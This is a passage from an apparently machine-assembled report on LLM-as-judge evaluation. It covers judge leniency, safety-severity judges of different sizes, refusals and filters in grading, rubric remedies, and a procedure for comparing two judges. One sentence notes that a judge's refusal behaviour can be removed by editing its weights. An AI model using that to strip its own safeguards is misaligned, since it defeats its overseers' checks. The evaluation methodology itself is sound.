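where $y_{ijk}$ is the logit of the score that judge $k$ gave test-taker $i$ on problem $j$. The test-taker's ability is $\theta_i$, the problem's difficulty is $b_j$, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the problem separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The judge's leniency is $\gamma_k$, and the five values of $\gamma_k$ sum to zero. The term $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is whatever error remains.

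| Judge | Leniency $\gamma_k$ | Average error in ability, uncorrected | Average error in ability, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.560 | +0.356 | +0.043 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | +0.485 | +0.317 | +0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.208 | −0.180 | −0.064 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.296 | −0.151 | +0.015 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.541 | −0.354 | −0.051 |

The most lenient and the harshest judge were 1.10 logits apart. The one open-weight judge was nearly as lenient as Gemini 3 Flash. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash was 0.86 logits harsher than Gemini 3 Flash. Sunkavalli's essay audit also found a large change in severity between versions.

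Suppose two models give equally good answers, and a judge of average leniency would score both 0.60, or 0.405 logits. Gemini 3 Flash, with a leniency of 0.560 logits, grades the first model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, with a leniency of −0.541, grades the second. The first model gets 0.405 + 0.560 = 0.965 logits, a score of 0.72. The second gets 0.405 − 0.541 = −0.136 logits, a score of 0.47. The first model appears 0.25 better only because its judge is more lenient. Subtracting each judge's leniency from the logits returns both scores to 0.60.

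The judges' average raw scores differed by at most 8.2 points, much less than in this example, probably because the same shift in logits moves a score near 0 or 1 much less than one in the middle. The differences in leniency are still large enough to mislead. GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort ranks 17th on the benchmark, with an ability of 0.596. If a typical error were left uncorrected, its ability would appear as about 0.95 under Gemini 3 Flash (roughly 15th place) and 0.24 under Haiku (roughly 20th). That difference of 0.71 is larger than the 0.62 GPT-5.4 gained from going from low to high reasoning effort.

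With the correction, abilities estimated from a single judge differed from those estimated from all five by 0.10 to 0.16 logits on average, and no test-taker moved more than three places in the ranking. The correction covers only the five judges in the fit. Any other judge, including a new version of one of the five, first has to grade the problem bank so that researchers can estimate its leniency.

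The method also assumes that a judge is equally lenient across all problems and agents. The GIM judges agreed less on problems about following constraints (kappa 0.682) than on quantitative ones (0.868). In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the gaps between the two judges' average scores convert to about 0.64, 0.72 and 0.16 logits for the three agents, so no single constant would have corrected all three.

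Part of what GIM measures as leniency may come from a judge's reported confidence rather than its reading of the rubric. The score for each criterion is the judge's verdict multiplied by its stated confidence. A judge that considers a criterion fully met but reports 95% confidence therefore gives 0.95, which after conversion is about 4 logits below a perfect score. Two judges could reach identical verdicts and still differ in $\gamma_k$ because one usually reports lower confidence.

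### Safety scoring with five sizes of judge

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, studied how a public agency could compare the safety of models when there are no labelled test answers in its language. Their test case was Norwegian. One model questions the model under test, and a judge rates the severity of any failure in the conversation on a five-level scale. The five judges were GPT-5 and four Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters.

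Gautam and colleagues measured how often smaller judges passed a conversation or rated it low severity when GPT-5 had rated it high or critical. The 4-billion-parameter judge did so in 44% of cases, and the 35- and 122-billion-parameter judges in about 10%. When GPT-5 graded again, it missed 4% of the conversations it had earlier rated high or critical. The researchers also consider the 9-billion-parameter judge unsuitable.

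The smallest judge was therefore much more lenient than GPT-5 about serious failures, and going from 35 to 122 billion parameters made little further difference. *Judging the Judges* similarly found that small judges generally accepted more wrong answers to trivia questions.

GPT-5's ratings can also be wrong, however, and using them as the reference favours judges with similar capabilities or training, which tend to read the rubric the same way and make the same mistakes. Suppose GPT-5 rates 100 conversations as serious and is wrong about ten of them. A judge that correctly passes those ten and agrees on the rest would appear to miss 10%, while a judge that repeats GPT-5's mistakes would appear to miss none. The 10% miss rate for the two larger Qwen judges could therefore include some cases they rated correctly. GPT-5 would have to be wrong very often to account for the smallest judge's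 44%.

The measure also ignores false alarms. A judge that rated every conversation critical would have a perfect score on it.

When comparing two models, the choice among the 35-billion-parameter judge, the 122-billion-parameter judge and GPT-5 may matter less than these figures suggest. Those judges mostly disagreed by one severity level and rarely about whether a failure was critical, and any offset that applies equally to both models cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Gautam and colleagues recommend reporting such differences and treating any change of judge as a change of measuring instrument.

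### Fixed weights, decoding and refusals

Open-weight judges can be small or large. The open-weight models tested in *K-Bench* included Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion. Open-weight judges differ from proprietary ones in how much of the grading process the user can control.

Users who download a judge can run the same model again years later, while a company can change a hosted one without notice. Running the judge locally also keeps sensitive text on the user's own machines, which is one of Gautam and colleagues' main reasons for recommending it. Their Qwen judges were quantized, meaning that each parameter was stored with less precision to save memory. A quantized copy can give different scores from the original, so users should keep the exact file they ran and record which one it was.

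A user's control over decoding, the step in which the model chooses each word, depends on who runs the model. A user with suitable software can make a local judge fully repeatable, but users cannot set the temperature on several hosted reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. Many users also access large open-weight models through a hosting company and lose much of this control.

There is less evidence about refusals by judges. Biskupski and Kleber excluded some judges because content filters blocked the material. *K-Bench* completed all 4,806 gradings, but it had already dropped 22 of its original 200 requests because at least one model under test refused them. Two of the three judges were also models under test, so this step probably removed the requests those two were most likely to refuse to grade.

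In *MA-Bench*, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs, and the model averaged 0.428 with those briefs and 0.510 without them. A judge that refused to grade the most sensitive answers could distort results in a similar way, especially if the software recorded each refusal as a zero. Running a downloaded model avoids a company's external filter, but the model's training can still make it refuse. Researchers can remove this behaviour by editing the weights, as in some of the models Gautam and colleagues tested, but the edited model is a new judge and needs its own checks.

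### Making two judges agree more closely

Giving judges a reference answer has one of the clearest measured effects. In Lin's study, the ICC fell sharply only when the judges no longer had the official answer.

Huang and colleagues found that making a vague criterion checkable also increases agreement among capable judges. GIM problem writers had to write criteria such as "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters", not just "Calculates the length of side AB". The first version gives the judge the correct length as well as a standard, so the judge no longer has to work out the length. Patel and colleagues also tried each rubric on several judges and rewrote criteria that repeatedly drew low confidence. They do not report how much the rewriting improved agreement.

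A rubric can also state how to score doubtful cases. *MA-Bench* tested two versions of its scoring rules with GPT-5.6. The stricter version, which fails any item that the brief does not clearly satisfy, gave a kappa of 0.54 with the majority of four human planners, and the softer one gave 0.46. Under the strict rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.43 and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.34. *MA-Bench* used the planners' verdicts to choose both the rules and the main judge, which favours GPT-5.6 in this comparison. Wording that suits one judge may not suit another, so it needs testing on both.

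Adding graded examples to the prompt had a small effect in Rao and Callison-Burch's study. With five examples, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy in grading chemistry answers rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 of its 819 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combined several remedies in a method called RULERS. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the software locks it so that the judge uses the same items for every answer. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and must cite evidence from the answer. A program checks this evidence against the text. A statistical model then converts the results to the human scale, using 200 answers that people have scored.

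The table gives agreement with human scores on a set of student essays, measured with quadratic weighted kappa.

| Judge | One overall score | Each trait scored separately | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.458 | 0.557 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o | 0.443 | 0.494 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.197 | 0.423 | 0.683 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.480 | 0.494 | 0.718 |

RULERS nearly eliminated the differences between these judges, reducing the gap between the best and worst from 0.283 to 0.035. The smallest open-weight judge came close to GPT-4o. The result was weaker on summaries, where Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.206 with RULERS and 0.259 with a simpler checklist method.

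The other methods in the table did not use the 200 scored answers, so the comparison favours RULERS. The final step adjusts each judge's scores to roughly match the distribution of the human scores, which would remove most differences in leniency even without the checklist or the evidence. Hong and colleagues report that, in further tests, this step alone does not explain the gains. The step also has to be refitted whenever the judge changes.

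Evidence checks would catch only some kinds of over-interpretation. In the router example, they would catch a judge that gave credit for a warning the answer did not contain, but not one that deducted a point because the answer lacked a warning the rubric never asked for. The locked checklist could prevent that deduction, unless the model that wrote the checklist had added an item for the warning.

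Some evidence goes against breaking a rubric into parts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods across five models and four expert-graded benchmarks. A single simple rubric gave the largest and most reliable reduction in error, between 9 and 25 percentage points. Splitting the criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. A list of items showed no consistent advantage, though the report suggests that it may help small models or tasks with many criteria.

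Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of scoring each trait separately depends on the task. It helped all four judges on the essays, especially Llama 3.1 8B, but on the summaries it reduced GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 0.328 to 0.089. A procedure can also bring judges closer together, as item-by-item grading with reasoning did in *RubricEval*, without bringing any of them closer to expert scores. The safest course is to try both forms of the rubric on answers that people have scored.

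Averaging scores from a normal and a reversed scale has shown no consistent advantage over averaging repeated runs. An anchor set is worth keeping alongside any other remedy, and Sunkavalli's audit suggests that 20 to 30 answers are usually enough for one.

### Testing one rubric on two judges

The following procedure needs a few dozen answers and some human grading.

1. **Record the settings.** Write down each judge's exact version, reasoning effort and temperature. For a downloaded model, also record the file and its precision. Give both judges the same prompt, including a reference answer if one exists and a rule for doubtful cases.

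2. **Build an anchor set.** Collect at least 30 answers that range from poor to excellent, with several near the pass mark. Have two people score them independently, so that their disagreement can serve as a yardstick.

3. **Measure each judge's own noise.** Have each judge grade every answer three times with the identical prompt. Count refusals and unusable outputs separately, not as zeros.

4. **Compare the judges.** Average each judge's three scores for every answer, then subtract one judge's average from the other's. The mean of these differences is the gap in leniency. If their standard deviation is 0.8 points, 30 answers locate the gap to within about 0.3 points, since $2 \times 0.8/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.29$. Compare the rankings too, and count the answers that pass under one judge and fail under the other.

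5. **Look for unstated criteria.** Take the ten answers on which the judges differ most, and have a person mark every reason in the judges' explanations that the rubric does not contain. Rewrite the criteria involved, using the human scores to decide what they should mean.

6. **Test the new wording.** Have both judges grade a fresh set of answers under the old and the new rubric. If the gap shrinks, the old wording caused part of it. If it stays the same, the likelier causes are differences in knowledge or general severity.

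7. **Adjust the scores or use one judge.** If the remaining gap is similar for weak and strong answers, subtract it. If it varies, use a single judge for all scores that people will compare with each other, and have a person check answers near the pass mark.

8. **Repeat after every change.** Grade the anchor set again whenever the model, its version, the prompt or the hosting company changes.
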